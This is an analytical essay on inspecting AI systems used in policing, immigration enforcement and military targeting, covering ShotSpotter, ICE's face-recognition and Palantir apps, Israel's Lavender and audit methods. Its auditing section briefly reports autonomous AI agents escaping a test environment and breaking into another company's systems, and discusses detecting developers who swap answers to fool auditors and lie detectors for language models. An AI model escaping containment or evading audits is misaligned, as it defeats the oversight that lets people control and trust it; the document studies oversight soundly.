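Smith reported in March 2019 that officers had chosen and tracked "chronic offenders" inconsistently. About 44% of the people on the list had at most one arrest for a violent crime, and about half had no arrest for a gun crime. The program was supposed to find the city's most violent people. Arrests are an imperfect guide to who is dangerous, but the program used them as evidence too, and by that measure it had often failed.

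He could conclude much less about PredPol. Even with full access, he could not tell whether the program had reduced crime, because the agency had not reliably recorded how long officers spent in the marked boxes, and crime in a neighborhood rises and falls for many other reasons.

The department had suspended the list of chronic offenders in August 2018, before Smith finished. The police chief, Michel Moore, ended the rest of LASER in April 2019. He ended PredPol a year later and attributed that decision to the pandemic's effect on the budget. Smith's findings probably helped to end LASER, but there is less reason to think they ended PredPol, since he had not shown that it failed.

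### Gunshot alerts in Chicago

ShotSpotter is a network of street microphones with software that picks out sounds likely to be gunfire. A company employee listens to each recording before the police receive an alert. Chicago's Office of Inspector General compared these alerts with police records of what officers did when they arrived, and published the results in August 2021.

Between January 2020 and May 2021, the company sent 50,176 alerts that it had confirmed as probable gunfire. The police recorded evidence of a gun crime for about 4,600 of them (9.1%). Officers therefore responded to an average of 88 alerts a day without recording any. The office could link only about 2% of alerts to a written report of a street stop.

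The company answered that missing evidence does not mean there was no gunfire, and it advertised an accuracy of 97%. The two figures are compatible because they measure different things. The company relied on police departments to report mistakes, so an alert counted as correct if nobody complained. The inspector general's figure may understate accuracy, because a revolver leaves no casings on the ground and witnesses may not talk to the police, but it is a better guide to how often alerts helped investigators. A comparison with ordinary emergency calls about gunfire, which also often turn up no evidence, would have shown whether the alerts did any better.

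The inspector general's staff also read reports of street stops and found that some officers had cited the frequency of alerts in an area as part of their reason for stopping or searching someone. A person could therefore come under suspicion because of noises that microphones had picked up nearby on other days, and testing the microphones could not have revealed this.

The city had already extended the contract to August 2023 by the time the report came out, and later extended it again. The report gave ShotSpotter's opponents their best statistic, but the city kept the service for three more years. Brandon Johnson, who had promised to drop it when he ran for mayor, ended it in September 2024 against the wishes of most of the City Council. Supporters argued that alerts bring officers and ambulances to victims when nobody has called for help, and the inspector general's figures neither support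 nor refute this.

### Apps for finding immigrants

In June 2025 the technology news site 404 Media reported, from leaked emails, that ICE, the immigration enforcement agency, had a face-recognition app called Mobile Fortify. An officer photographs someone with a phone, and the app sends the picture to Customs and Border Protection, whose systems search for a match among roughly 200 million images. ICE had begun using the app about five weeks before the 404 Media report. The Department of Homeland Security first listed it in its public inventory of AI uses in January 2026, according to the government technology news site FedScoop. Biometric Update's *ICE facial recognition app Mobile Fortify powered by NEC* reports that the inventory also named NEC as the supplier.

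Officers appear to have given the results great weight. In the fall of 2025, Representative Bennie Thompson told 404 Media that ICE officials had said a match was a "definitive" determination of a person's status and that an officer could trust it over a birth certificate. In a joint letter published by the privacy group EPIC (2025), campaigners objected that the department's latest known policy forbade using face recognition as the sole basis for enforcement.

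The error rate therefore matters, but no one has published it. Searching millions of faces is more likely to turn up a lookalike than comparing a traveler with one passport photograph. Illinois and Chicago claimed in a January 2026 lawsuit that officers had used the app more than 100,000 times. At that volume, one wrong match in every 500 uses would mean more than 200 wrong matches. The same month, 404 Media reported testimony in an Oregon court that the app had returned two different wrong names for one detained woman, though a single case can't show how often such errors happen.

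ICE's other new app, ELITE, comes from the data company Palantir and helps officers choose whom to look for. 404 Media obtained its user guide. According to the summary of the guide in Tech Policy Press' *DHS AI Surveillance Arsenal Grows as Agency Defies Courts*, ELITE fills a map with possible deportation targets and gives officers a dossier on each, with a "confidence score" for the address. Some of the data come from the Department of Health and Human Services. To learn how reliable a score of 90 is, an outsider would have to compare many scores with the addresses where officers actually found people, and ICE has released nothing that would allow this.

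*ICE Gave New Hires Access to Restricted Info on Palantir App* (Loftus, 2026), published in the Intercept in September, reported on who could use ELITE, the app in the title. Five ICE officials from different regions said it was standard on deportation officers' phones, and one recent recruit said new officers could open it before their background checks were complete. ICE had hurriedly added more than 12,000 employees. The government had never published the privacy assessment that the law requires for ELITE. Neither the department nor Palantir responded to the Intercept. Most of these officials were anonymous and they worked for the same agency, but they were in different places and described the same practice. An inspector could confirm it quickly by comparing the list of users with the list of completed checks.

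Other reporting shows how far these tools may spread. 404 Media published a leaked list of dozens of ICE surveillance tools in July 2026, according to Techdirt (*404 Media Scores Leaked Document Detailing The Dozens Of Surveillance Tools*, 2026). ICE also planned to let local police at potentially more than a thousand agencies check people's immigration status with a face-recognition app (Cox, *ICE’s Plan to Let Cops Around the Country Scan Faces*, 2026). Some local police already had the app by June (Anderson, *Some local police have access to an ICE facial recognition app*, 2026). In October, Kimery reported that ICE records described plans to move voter data into ELITE (*ICE voter data, nonprofit investigations expose expansive surveillance machinery*, 2026).

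### What the department's inspector general has examined

On January 29, 2026, Senators Mark Warner and Tim Kaine asked Joseph Cuffari, the inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security, to investigate the department's surveillance purchases. In their letter, published by Kaine's office, they noted that ICE alone had received $75 billion the year before, more than the FBI gets. Biometric Update's *Senators urge DHS watchdog to probe expanding use of biometric and surveillance* reports that the senators also wanted information on false positives from biometric systems.

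Cuffari's office announced an audit on February 4. In his reply to the senators, Cuffari (2026) said it would examine how the department collects biometric and personal data for immigration enforcement, and whether it manages, shares and secures the data lawfully. He said this would address "a number of" their questions. The stated objective does not include accuracy, so the audit may not show how often Mobile Fortify identifies the wrong person.

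The audit appears to have produced no public report by early December 2026. DHS OIG's *Oversight Reviews of DHS Immigration Enforcement Programs and Operations* (2026) lists it among eight reviews then in progress. The office gave no completion dates, which it said depend partly on access to information. At the time, the department was refusing Cuffari's staff access to several databases. His office also said it could warn Congress early about anything urgent, but the lack of a warning is only slightly reassuring, since the staff cannot warn anyone about problems in data they have not seen.

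The DHS inspector general's office has published findings about face recognition at airports, where TSA compares travelers with their identity documents. *DHS watchdog finds TSA lacked oversight of vendor access* (Kimery 2026) describes an audit in which the IG found that a supplier could extract images of passports and driver's licenses without the agency's knowledge. *DHS Inspector General Finds That TSA is Not Properly Safeguarding* (Cope and Ladun 2026) discusses a published summary that criticizes how TSA protects passengers' face data. Reporters would have had trouble discovering the supplier's access, because travelers could not notice it and the agency had not. But these findings concern the security of the data rather than the accuracy of the matches.

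The IG came much closer to measuring performance in an August 2026 report on RAVEn, a data-analysis platform (not necessarily AI) that ICE's criminal investigators had used since November 2022. The department had spent more than $150 million on it. *‘Atrocious’ tech hurt ICE investigation branch efforts to counter fentanyl influx* (Wilkinson, 2026) reports that users told the auditors RAVEn often crashed, took a lot of manual searching and did not generate leads. Usage rates were also low, and ICE had begun shutting the platform down after three years, so these were probably more than the usual complaints about new software. The auditors concluded that RAVEn had slowed fentanyl investigations.

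ICE agreed to set up a process by June 30, 2027, for evaluating such tools before it deploys them. But the inspector general addressed this recommendation to the head of the criminal investigations branch. The deportation officers who have ELITE on their phones belong to a different branch, so the new process may not cover it.

### The department's AI inventory

Federal law requires agencies to keep an inventory of their AI uses and publish it where practicable. The White House budget office sets the details. It calls a system "high-impact" if its output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. It requires agencies to test such systems before use, assess their effects, monitor them and provide human oversight.

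The Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, had been trying to improve these inventories for years. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) found incomplete or inaccurate data in 15 of the 20 inventories it examined and told the department to fix its own. The department sent its 2023 inventory in response, but GAO found that gaps remained. In a separate report, GAO checked two cybersecurity entries in the department's inventory and found that one of the systems was not AI.

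In February 2026 GAO found that the latest DHS AI inventory contained the required information. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Required Information in DHS AI Inventory; Oversight Questions Remain* explains that this finding did not establish whether any system gave accurate results. The entry for Mobile Fortify, for example, gives no error rate. In it, ICE states that it does not own, train, test or evaluate the matching models, which belong to Customs and Border Protection. Asked about monitoring for harm to privacy and civil rights, ICE answers, "Yes, sufficient monitoring protocols have been established," but gives no results from the monitoring.

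The department also changed the inventory after GAO's finding. An update dated June 12 and posted in July filled in most of the missing safeguards for high-impact systems, three months after the budget office's deadline. FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) reports other changes. ICE moved a license-plate reader that had been operating since September 2025 back to "pilot" status, which exempts it from the minimum safeguards if the pilot is small and short, and deleted what it had written about those safeguards. Customs and Border Protection reclassified an identity app for travelers as not high-impact and erased its safeguard entries without giving a reason. ICE also disclosed that a translation tool for immigration interviews had been in use for a year while the inventory listed it as not yet deployed, which corrected an error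 in the version GAO had approved.

The update also retired ICE's "Hurricane Score", which since 2019 had rated people from one to five on how likely they were to abscond while their immigration cases continued. Valerie Wirtschafter, a researcher at the Brookings Institution, guessed that the score had not helped. After seven years of its use, outsiders still could not tell whether people with higher scores had absconded more often.

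Much depends on which systems the department counts as high-impact. It first presumed that ELITE was high-impact, then determined that it was not, because officers review the addresses before acting. Froude (2026), in *The Influence of AI on Human Decisions in DHS Surveillance*, calls this reasoning a fallacy because people who have seen a system's output cannot judge as if they had not. Her best example is a network of border towers that alert agents when they detect a person. The department says the towers only alert agents, but agents cannot watch the whole border themselves, so the alerts largely decide where they go. Froude goes too far in suggesting that the department keeps all its immigration tools off the high-impact list, since Mobile Fortify is on it, but she is right that human review alone should not settle whether a system is high-impact. The department could support its position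 by publishing how often officers reject an address that ELITE suggests, because if they almost never do, the software is in effect choosing the addresses.

On October 21, 2026, Levinson-Waldman and Stafford (2026), in *DHS’s AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law*, argued that the department and ICE had failed to meet even the Trump administration's minimal standards. EconoTimes reports that they also found the inventory too short on detail for the public to assess the risks of particular systems. Their finding does not really contradict GAO's, because GAO had checked whether the required information was present. An overseer can learn from a complete inventory which systems to ask about, but even this benefit is uncertain here because the IG had found, in an earlier audit, 66 AI uses that the department left out of public reporting without formal justification. Biometric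 Update's *DHS’s compliance with AI privacy, civil liberties requirements lacking, IG says* reports the IG's warning that weak governance of AI put people's safety and rights at greater risk.

The Department of Homeland Security's AI rules may now matter less. *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy* (Wilkinson, 2026) reports that the department issued a new AI policy in October that lets its chief AI officer waive any requirement, including the bans on certain uses. An overseer who checks whether the department follows its policy could find full compliance where an official had waived the rule.

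### Israel's Lavender system

In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham described an Israeli military system called Lavender in the Israel-based news outlets *+972 Magazine* and *Local Call*. Six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war in Gaza told him that Lavender rated residents there by how likely they were to belong to an armed group, and had at one stage marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants. One officer recalled spending about 20 seconds on each name, mainly to check that the target was a man. Sources also said that in the early weeks of the war the army would accept 15 or 20 civilian deaths to kill one junior militant.

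Unlike most reporting on secret systems, Abraham's article included an error rate. According to his sources, the army had checked a random sample of several hundred names by hand and found that Lavender was right about 90% of the time. If that rate held for all 37,000 names, about 3,700 people on the list had no real link to an armed group. But the army changed how strictly it defined a militant, which would change the error rate. It also did not attack everyone on the list.

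The Israeli army denied using AI to identify militants or predict whether someone was a militant. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said analysts had to examine each target independently under international law and its own rules. It also denied having a policy of killing large numbers of people in their homes.

Both accounts agree that a system combined intelligence about individuals and that officers looked at the result, but they differ on whether the officers really checked it. Records of when a name appeared, when someone approved it and what that person opened in between could do much to settle this, but no independent body is known to have examined them. The *Guardian* published the officers' accounts the same day, but its story drew on the same interviews and so was not independent confirmation. Still, six people described similar practices,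 which is good evidence that the practices existed, though not of how common they were across the army.

António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, said he was deeply troubled by the reports, but they led to no public inspection. In August 2025 the same outlets and the *Guardian* revealed that an Israeli intelligence unit was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's servers. Microsoft investigated and cut the unit off from some services the next month. It could do this because it had its own business records and a contract it could enforce. No supplier is known to have had similar leverage over Lavender.

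### The school in Minab

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on February 28, 2026. American forces used Maven, a targeting system built by Palantir, and struck more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One strike hit an elementary school in Minab and killed 123 children, according to the count that two members of Congress later used.

Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026) describes press reports, citing American officials, that blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026). Both accounts could be true. If the military's records still described the building as a military site, Maven could have displayed them correctly and still sent officers to the wrong target. Software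 that helps officers approve targets faster also leaves them less time to notice an old record, so AI could have contributed to the deaths even if nothing malfunctioned.

The Pentagon had opened an inquiry that could distinguish between these explanations, but it had not released the findings by November 26, almost nine months after the war began. Some delay is reasonable when the evidence includes intelligence sources. It is harder to justify withholding for so long basic conclusions such as how old the information about the building was and whether anyone had checked it before the strike.

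On October 29 Representatives Jamie Raskin and Robert Garcia, the senior Democrats on the House Judiciary and Oversight committees, asked the White House for a closed briefing by November 11. Wilkinson (2026), in *Trump’s AI use to inform military operations questioned by House duo*, reports that their letter was mainly about President Trump's own chatbot conversations, including one in which he reportedly asked Grok, Elon Musk's AI model, how Venezuelans would react to the capture of their president. Raskin and Garcia mentioned Minab only as another example of misuse, along with a near miss in which the military prepared to intercept a misidentified ship. They said the near miss could have started a war with China. So even a full answer to the letter might have explained little about the school. As members of the minority they could not compel an answer, and there is no public sign that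 the White House agreed to the briefing. Both men are likely to lead their committees from January 2027, when they could issue subpoenas.

Their questions about record-keeping may prove more useful than the rest of the letter. They argued that the law on presidential records covers what Trump and his staff type into a chatbot and its answers. The National Archives says officials at other agencies should keep AI results they rely on to make decisions, but it lets each agency judge when that applies. If nobody keeps a system's output, a later inquiry will have to depend on what officers remember.

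### Who found what

| System | How outsiders learned of it | Published evidence of performance | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles chronic offender list | Campaigners' lawsuit for records | City inspector general, 2019 | Ended |
| ShotSpotter in Chicago | City announcements | City inspector general, 2021 | Ended 2024 |
| RAVEn | Department's own publications | Homeland Security IG, 2026 | Being shut down |
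| Mobile Fortify | Leaked emails, 404 Media | One woman's case in court | In use |
| ELITE | User guide, 404 Media | None | In use |
| Lavender | Six officers, *+972 Magazine* | Officers' account of an internal check | Unknown |
| Maven in the Minab strike | Officials speaking to the press | None; Pentagon inquiry unpublished | In use |

The three systems that an inspector measured have ended or are shutting down, while most of the others are still in use, but this does not prove that measurement ends bad systems. Los Angeles had suspended its list before the inspector general reported, ICE was already replacing RAVEn, and Chicago kept ShotSpotter for three years afterward. Inspectors may also have found it easier to get records about systems that were already losing support.

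Reporters can also measure performance when they obtain the kind of records that inspectors have. In 2023 Aaron Sankin and Surya Mattu of The Markup, a nonprofit newsroom, obtained 23,631 predictions that PredPol's software had made for Plainfield, New Jersey, in 2018. They found that fewer than 100 of the predictions, under 0.5%, matched crimes reported to the police. The Los Angeles inspector general had asked whether PredPol reduced crime, which is much harder to determine than whether its predictions were right.

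Reporters and campaigners also showed inspectors what to investigate. The Los Angeles review followed the campaigners' lawsuit, and Warner and Kaine wrote to Cuffari after months of stories about ICE's surveillance. The Los Angeles inspector general had the department's data and published his results within about a year. Cuffari's audit has been running for ten months and may not measure Mobile Fortify's error rate.

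## Inspecting an AI enforcement system

The legal scholar Ashley Deeks calls the main difficulty in overseeing secret uses of AI the "double black box." National security agencies already work out of public view. Deeks explains in Just Security's *The Double Black Box* that if they also rely on software whose inner workings nobody can follow, outsiders have even more trouble checking a decision, and the officials who made it may not fully understand how they reached it.

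An overseer with the right clearances can see at least some of what the government keeps secret. The opacity of the AI itself is less of an obstacle than it sounds, because an overseer can count a system's mistakes without knowing why it makes them. Chicago's inspector general, for example, learned a great deal about gunshot alerts from police records alone.

### What AI changes for an overseer

Software can produce more decisions than anyone could read. In 2017 the FBI ran about 3.1 million searches relating to Americans in data from NSA surveillance, according to *Data-driven Intelligence Oversight* (Vieth and Wetzling, 2019), a study of how European overseers could use technology. An inspector who spent one minute on each search would need more than 30 years to review them all. An automated system could run many more searches than the people who ran these.

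The reasons for a decision may also be impossible to recover. Deeks argues in *Secret Reason-Giving* that officials make better decisions and are more constrained when they have to justify them, even in a classified memo. They write for the colleagues who will carry out the decision, for later administrations, and for an imagined public that may read the memo one day. A risk score of 87 gives those readers no reasons to evaluate. A language model will supply an explanation if asked, but it may not describe what the software did.

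A system that an overseer examined in March may behave differently after an update in June. A company may also own the best evidence about it. The Miller Center's *Losing public law values*, an excerpt from Deeks's 2025 book, points out that government lawyers already struggle to trace the data their own agency used to train a system, and that a contractor's data are even harder to trace. Freedom of information law does not apply to contractors. If something goes wrong, the agency can blame the vendor, which can in turn blame how officers used the product.

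Overseers may not know which incidents involve AI. Legislators, for example, may not know whether analysts used AI to produce an important intelligence report, so they may not think to ask whether AI caused an error. Faiza Patel, a civil liberties lawyer at the Brennan Center, makes this point in *Peering into the ‘Double Black Box’ of National Security and AI* (2025), a review of Deeks's book.

### The inspection in order

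| Step | Access needed | Skills needed |
|---|---|---|
| List the systems and their legal basis | Inventories, contracts, budgets, legal opinions | Law, procurement |
| Obtain instructions, versions and logs | The agency's live systems and the vendor's records | Databases, computer security |
| Test on cases the agency did not choose | Permission to run the system as officers use it | Software testing, knowledge of the agency's work |
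| Measure errors by group | Test results, correct answers, each person's group | Statistics |
| Check whether reviewers overrule the system | A record of every review, and the reviewers themselves | Statistics, interviewing |
| Trace a sample from alert to consequence | Case files from every agency involved | Investigation, law |
| Repeat after updates | Notice of changes, copies of old versions | Software testing |

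Few overseers have staff with all these skills. The American privacy board had one technologist among its 25 staff at the end of 2023. National audit offices have had to write their own guidance. The Dutch Court of Audit checks an algorithm's governance, model and data, privacy, computer controls and ethics. INTOSAI Journal's *Developing an Audit Framework for Algorithms* reports that the criteria for the model and data were the hardest to develop. In joint guidance described in INTOSAI Journal's *Auditing Machine Learning Algorithms*, auditors from Norway, Finland, Germany, the Netherlands and Britain recommend examining the surrounding computer systems as well as the model.

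Inspectors need to know which AI systems exist before they can ask about them, so Canada's review agency, NSIRA, began broadly in October 2025. Its *Review of the Use and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in National Security* (2025) announces a study of how departments define, use and govern AI, and was sent to organizations as different as the domestic spy service and the Canadian Food Inspection Agency. NSIRA said it might also inspect some systems itself. According to about:intel, Denmark's oversight board maps the devices, storage locations and software that the intelligence services use, then decides where to spend its time based on the risks.

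Listing these systems became harder in the United States on June 5, 2026, when the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) rescinded a 2024 memorandum under which agencies had to keep annual inventories of high-impact national security AI. EPIC objects in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that the old framework also banned some uses and set minimum safeguards for others, while the new memorandum does neither. NSPM-11 did order a new governance policy, with reporting requirements, within 90 days. That deadline passed in early September, but no such policy appears to be public.

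A memorandum cannot repeal a statute, however, and Congress had written some duties into the defense policy act for fiscal 2026. According to Toh's *The Good, Bad and Really Weird AI Provisions* (2025), intelligence agencies must track how well their AI performs, and the Pentagon must tell Congress when it waives its rules on autonomous weapons. Apollo Research's *AI Security in the NDAA* (2025) adds that a Pentagon team must develop a standard way to assess the AI models the department uses. An inspector can ask for all the records these duties produce and compare them with contracts, budgets and the apps on officers' phones.

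For each system, the inspector also needs to know which law allows it and whether a person is meant to make the judgement under that law. A lawyer can answer both questions before testing begins, and the answers may make testing unnecessary.

**Obtaining the records.** The instructions include the settings as well as the manual. The most important setting is often the score at which the system raises an alert, since lowering it can add thousands of people to a list without any change to the software. The logs should show who used the system, when, what they searched for and what it returned. Vieth and Wetzling found that some logs record little more than "file changed", which is almost useless. Emil Bock Greve, who headed the Danish board's secretariat, told them that overseers must also check that the logs are complete and correct. One simple test is to run a few searches and see whether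 they appear in the log.

In 2019 Vieth and Wetzling identified six oversight bodies, in Britain, Denmark, the Netherlands, Norway, Sweden and Switzerland, that could log into the intelligence services' own systems and retrieve the data they chose. British inspectors drew random samples of MI5's requests to examine bulk communications data, and could call up every request containing the word "journalist". Such access lets inspectors arrive unannounced, and officers cannot predict which of their searches someone will check. Exporting a copy of the logs also helps, because the agency cannot alter the copy later.

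The vendor's records are harder to get unless the contract provides for them. The 2026 act requires intelligence agencies to draft model contract terms on rights to technical data but, as Toh points out, does not require them to use those terms. *Governance of data purchases by European intelligence agencies*, published by interface, proposes letting overseers demand information from companies directly. This would help most when the agency had never asked the company for that information.

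To test a face-matching app, for example, an inspector could photograph volunteers, some of whom are in the database, in the poor light and at the awkward angles that officers deal with, and see whom the app identifies. The European Data Protection Board's *Checklist for AI Auditing* (2024) says that an audit should examine a system as an organization has actually implemented it. A vendor's laboratory result for a different version or alert setting is a poor substitute for testing the system in use.

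The agency might also cheat. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) trained 1,500 small classifiers, programs that sort cases into two categories, and simulated a developer who sometimes answered a query with the program's response to a different one. They then trained an auditing program to detect the swaps. With only the final yes-or-no answers, it did no better than chance, however many queries it made. It did better with access to the classifier's raw scores, and better still with access to the internal calculations. These classifiers used only five pieces of information about each case, so the exact results may not apply to a large system. But the basic problem does, because a yes-or-no answer doesn't show which query produced it.

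An inspector who cannot see inside the system can still make cheating difficult by running unannounced tests on an officer's own device. Sending the agency a list of test cases and waiting for the answers is a much weaker check.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) calls access to a model's outputs alone black-box access, and access to its full internal workings white-box access. It notes that outsiders testing the most advanced commercial models often get only black-box access, at the developer's discretion. Even a serious incident may not change this. After autonomous OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, the only outside investigators were three researchers who spent six days at OpenAI's offices. Goyal and colleagues report that they had to keep to seven agreed questions and could not query the main model involved.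 A government inspector should have the right to add questions after seeing the first answers.

**Measuring errors by group.** An average can hide the fact that a system works well for most people and badly for a few. For measuring this gap, the number of test cases matters more than access to the software's internals. When Goyal and colleagues estimated how differently 1,650 classifiers treated two groups, extra queries and computing power usually reduced the error in the estimates much more than access to the internals did.

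Suppose an app wrongly flags 2% of innocent people in one group and 4% in another. If the inspector tests 100 innocent people from each group, the expected number of errors is two in the first and four in the second, a difference that could easily be luck. With 2,000 from each, the expected numbers are 40 and 80, a difference that is unlikely to be luck. The inspector also needs to know the right answer for every case, because a difference in how often the app flags each group does not by itself show which flags are wrong.

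**Checking the human reviewers.** Agencies often say that a person reviews every result. If reviewers overrule the system in only 0.5% of cases, they may be approving almost everything without checking, or the system may nearly always be right. To find out, the inspector can plant cases known to be wrong and withdraw them before anyone acts on them. If reviewers reject only 2 of 50 planted errors, they will approve about 960 of every 1,000 wrongful flags.

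Inspectors can also use the logs to see how long a reviewer had each case open and whether they looked at anything besides the score. One of the most important claims about Israel's Lavender system came from an officer who remembered spending 20 seconds on each name, and inspectors could have used a log to confirm or refute it. Interviews are still necessary, because a reviewer may have spotted an error but feared the consequences of letting someone go.

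**Repeating the inspection.** Overseers could rerun their tests after each significant update, using some old cases for comparison and some new ones in case the vendor has tuned the software to the old ones. To do this, they need to know when the software changes. NSPM-11 tells agencies to ensure that no company can materially change a system they depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. It is meant to keep vendors from disabling military software, but an agency that has to approve each change will presumably keep a record of it, and overseers could ask to receive the same notice. The agency should also keep earlier versions, so that someone who challenges a decision from last year can have the case rerun on the version used to make it.

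### How many files to read

To find out what happened to real people, which tests cannot show, an inspector has to take a random sample of alerts and follow each one to its outcome. That may be a missed flight, a night in a cell or nothing at all. A case often passes through several agencies, and an inspector with access to only one of them may be unable to follow it to the end.

If a fraction e of all decisions is wrongful, the chance that a random sample of n files contains at least one of them is 1 − (1 − e)ⁿ. Setting this to 95% and solving for n gives:

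n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − e), or roughly 3 / e

| Wrongful decisions | Files needed | Time at half an hour per file |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 150 hours |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 1,500 hours |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 15,000 hours |

An inspector who works 1,600 hours a year could finish the second sample in just under a year. The third would take one inspector more than nine years, or a team of nine or ten about a year.

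These figures assume that the inspector recognizes every wrongful decision. With the 70% detection rate from the earlier example, the sample needed for a rate of 1 in 1,000 grows from 2,995 files to 4,279. Even with perfect detection, an inspector who finds no wrongful decisions in 2,995 files can be 95% confident that the rate is below 1 in 1,000, but a system that makes a million decisions a year could still make almost 1,000 wrongful ones.

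The calculation fails if the agency picks the files. If the agency leaves out every wrongful decision, the inspector will find none, even after reading 100,000 files. If it removes nine out of ten, a true rate of 1 in 1,000 looks like 1 in 10,000. The inspector then needs almost 30,000 files but has no reason to think that 2,995 are too few. The inspector should therefore draw the sample from the full log, using random numbers the agency has not seen, and treat any missing file as a finding.

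Random sampling also works badly when the abuse is aimed at a small group. Suppose a system flagged a million people in a year, including 20 critics of the government whom officers misused it to flag. A random sample of 2,995 files has only about a 6% chance of including any of the 20. But if the inspector suspects this kind of abuse and can identify the 400 journalists and activists whom the system flagged, reading 59 of their files, chosen at random, gives a 95% chance of finding a case and takes about 30 hours. An inspector therefore needs to take a random sample of everybody and sample more heavily from the groups that officials have most reason to target. Complaints and press reports suggest which groups those are.

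### Where AI makes oversight easier

Software can record every decision, the data behind it and the person who acted on it, whereas a police officer who stops someone on a hunch may leave no record of the reason. An inspector can also rerun a case with one detail changed, such as the person's nationality, and see whether the result changes. An inspector can't do this with an officer, who will remember the first decision and may not know, or admit, what influenced it.

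When a computer can recognize a violation, overseers can check every record instead of a sample. Some countries' laws, for example, require foreign intelligence services to filter out their own citizens' communications. Vieth and Wetzling suggest that overseers search the whole database for things the filter should have removed, such as domestic phone numbers, without telling the agency which ones they are looking for. A program could also find every search that lacked a warrant number, though a person would still have to judge whether the warrants were justified.

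Other violations are visible only as patterns, such as an analyst searching at odd hours or looking up one person again and again. Software can pick these out of the logs, but it will also flag a lot of innocent behavior. Suppose 100 of a million searches are improper, and a program catches 90% of those while wrongly flagging 1% of the rest. It will produce 10,089 alerts, of which only 90 are justified. Reviewing those alerts is still much more effective than reviewing the same number of searches picked at random, which would include only about one improper search.

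A program trained on past abuses may miss new ones. Goyal and colleagues found a similar problem in lie detectors they trained for four large language models. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the detectors averaged 0.99 on the kind of lie they had learned from but 0.67 on new kinds. Overseers should therefore keep reading some files at random and occasionally plant an improper search to see whether their software catches it.

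All of this depends on the agency keeping complete logs and on officers working within the system. An officer who reads an address on the screen and phones it to a friend leaves a record of the search but not of the call.

### Proposals for national security AI

*Regulating National Security AI Like Covert Action?* (Deeks 2023) proposes a law modeled on the covert action statute. It would cover AI tools that pose a significant risk of loss of life, or whose exposure could seriously damage America's military or diplomatic relations. Deeks's examples include tools that could start a war, use force on their own, or lead directly to decisions to detain or prosecute people. Before an agency used such a tool, the President would sign an "AI Determination" stating what the tool does and which agencies may use it. The President would also have to state that the tool is necessary for national security,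 that its use is lawful and that its benefits outweigh its risks. The President would notify certain congressional committees soon afterwards, and keep them "fully and currently informed" of significant failures and changes.

The signature would make it hard for a President to deny responsibility later, and preparing the document would force lawyers and senior officials to discuss the tool first. If this is too much for one President, Deeks would accept signatures from Cabinet members. According to Handrinos (2026), in *Accountability Within the Double Black Box*, she also thinks a law about procedure is more likely to pass than one about substance, because people who disagree about what AI should do can still agree on who must approve it.

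Patel objects that a covert action is a distinct event that officials can report, while an AI system may run continuously in the background, so it is unclear what would count as reportable. Legislators and their staff may also lack the expertise to evaluate what they receive. Congress could deal with the first problem by requiring notice of each new system, new use and major update, along with regular figures on errors and on how often reviewers overrule the software. The second problem requires staff with technical expertise, since legislators in the restricted briefings on wiretapping could do little with a notice and no technical help.

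The definition of a covered tool would also cause disputes. The Department of Homeland Security does not count its deportation app ELITE as high-impact, and would probably argue that the app does not lead "directly" to detention either. A better test would be whether officers would have gone to a given address without the software.

Deeks also proposes a Joint Committee on Artificial Intelligence, drawn from both chambers, with a permanent staff and a subcommittee for national security. The staff are the most valuable part, since they could build expertise that no member has time to acquire. But other committees could deny the joint committee access to their classified programs, so the law would have to guarantee that access.

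Another option is a dedicated expert board. Just Security's *An Oversight Model for AI in National Security* suggests expanding the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board or creating a new body. All the board's members would work full time. A senior official in every agency would have to tell the board about existing and proposed AI systems. The board could examine a system's training data, tests and models from the planning stage onward, and could recommend that an agency stop using it. Like the privacy board, it could obtain subpoenas for vendors.

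Such a board would need much more money than the privacy board, whose 2023 budget was $12.3 million, compared with $214.9 million for the inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security alone. It would also be easy to disable. A member of the privacy board said in Tech Policy Press' *Watching the Watchers* that the board could not release its study of face recognition at airports after it lost its quorum. Patel noted in July 2025, however, that a report had recently come out. A President could empty a new board's seats in the same way, and *Trump v. Slaughter* makes it uncertain whether Congress could prevent this.

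The board is probably the best of these proposals for the inspection described above, because it would have the specialists and could work across agencies. But it would need a congressional committee that wanted to act on its recommendations. Deeks's law would help both the board and the committee by making agencies disclose the systems.

### Overseeing an international body

If several states pool their data in one enforcement system, each national overseer may see only part of it. Vieth and Wetzling describe how this worked in Germany in 2019. The data protection authority could review a joint intelligence database only if Germany's foreign intelligence service ran it, and even then it could review only the data that German services had contributed. It could not review most of the foreign databases to which Germany supplied data. Yet an error may appear only when the system combines one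 country's records with another's, for example if it treats two people with the same name as one suspect.

An international body could instead admit a team of inspectors from rival states who hold security clearances. The earlier example of the hostile critic, who detects 90% of abuses but also condemns 30% of sound programs, suggests why their approval could be convincing. If the chance of abuse is 20% to begin with, it falls to about 0.5% when two independent critics of this kind both approve the program. However, both would approve a sound program only 49% of the time, so the states would need a way to settle disagreements. Rivals can also make deals, with each ignoring an abuse that benefits the other.

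The harder problem is that any inspector might be a spy. American and Soviet inspectors visited each other's missile bases under a 1987 treaty, but an enforcement system's files, unlike a count of missiles, might reveal who has been informing on whom. Rival inspectors could still test the system on their own cases, measure its errors and check whether reviewers overrule it without learning where any record came from. To trace real cases, they would need files with the sources removed, and they would have to trust whoever removed them not to remove anything else. As a safeguard, each state's inspectors could choose part of the sample, and the enforcement body could publicly report how many of the files they requested it had withheld.

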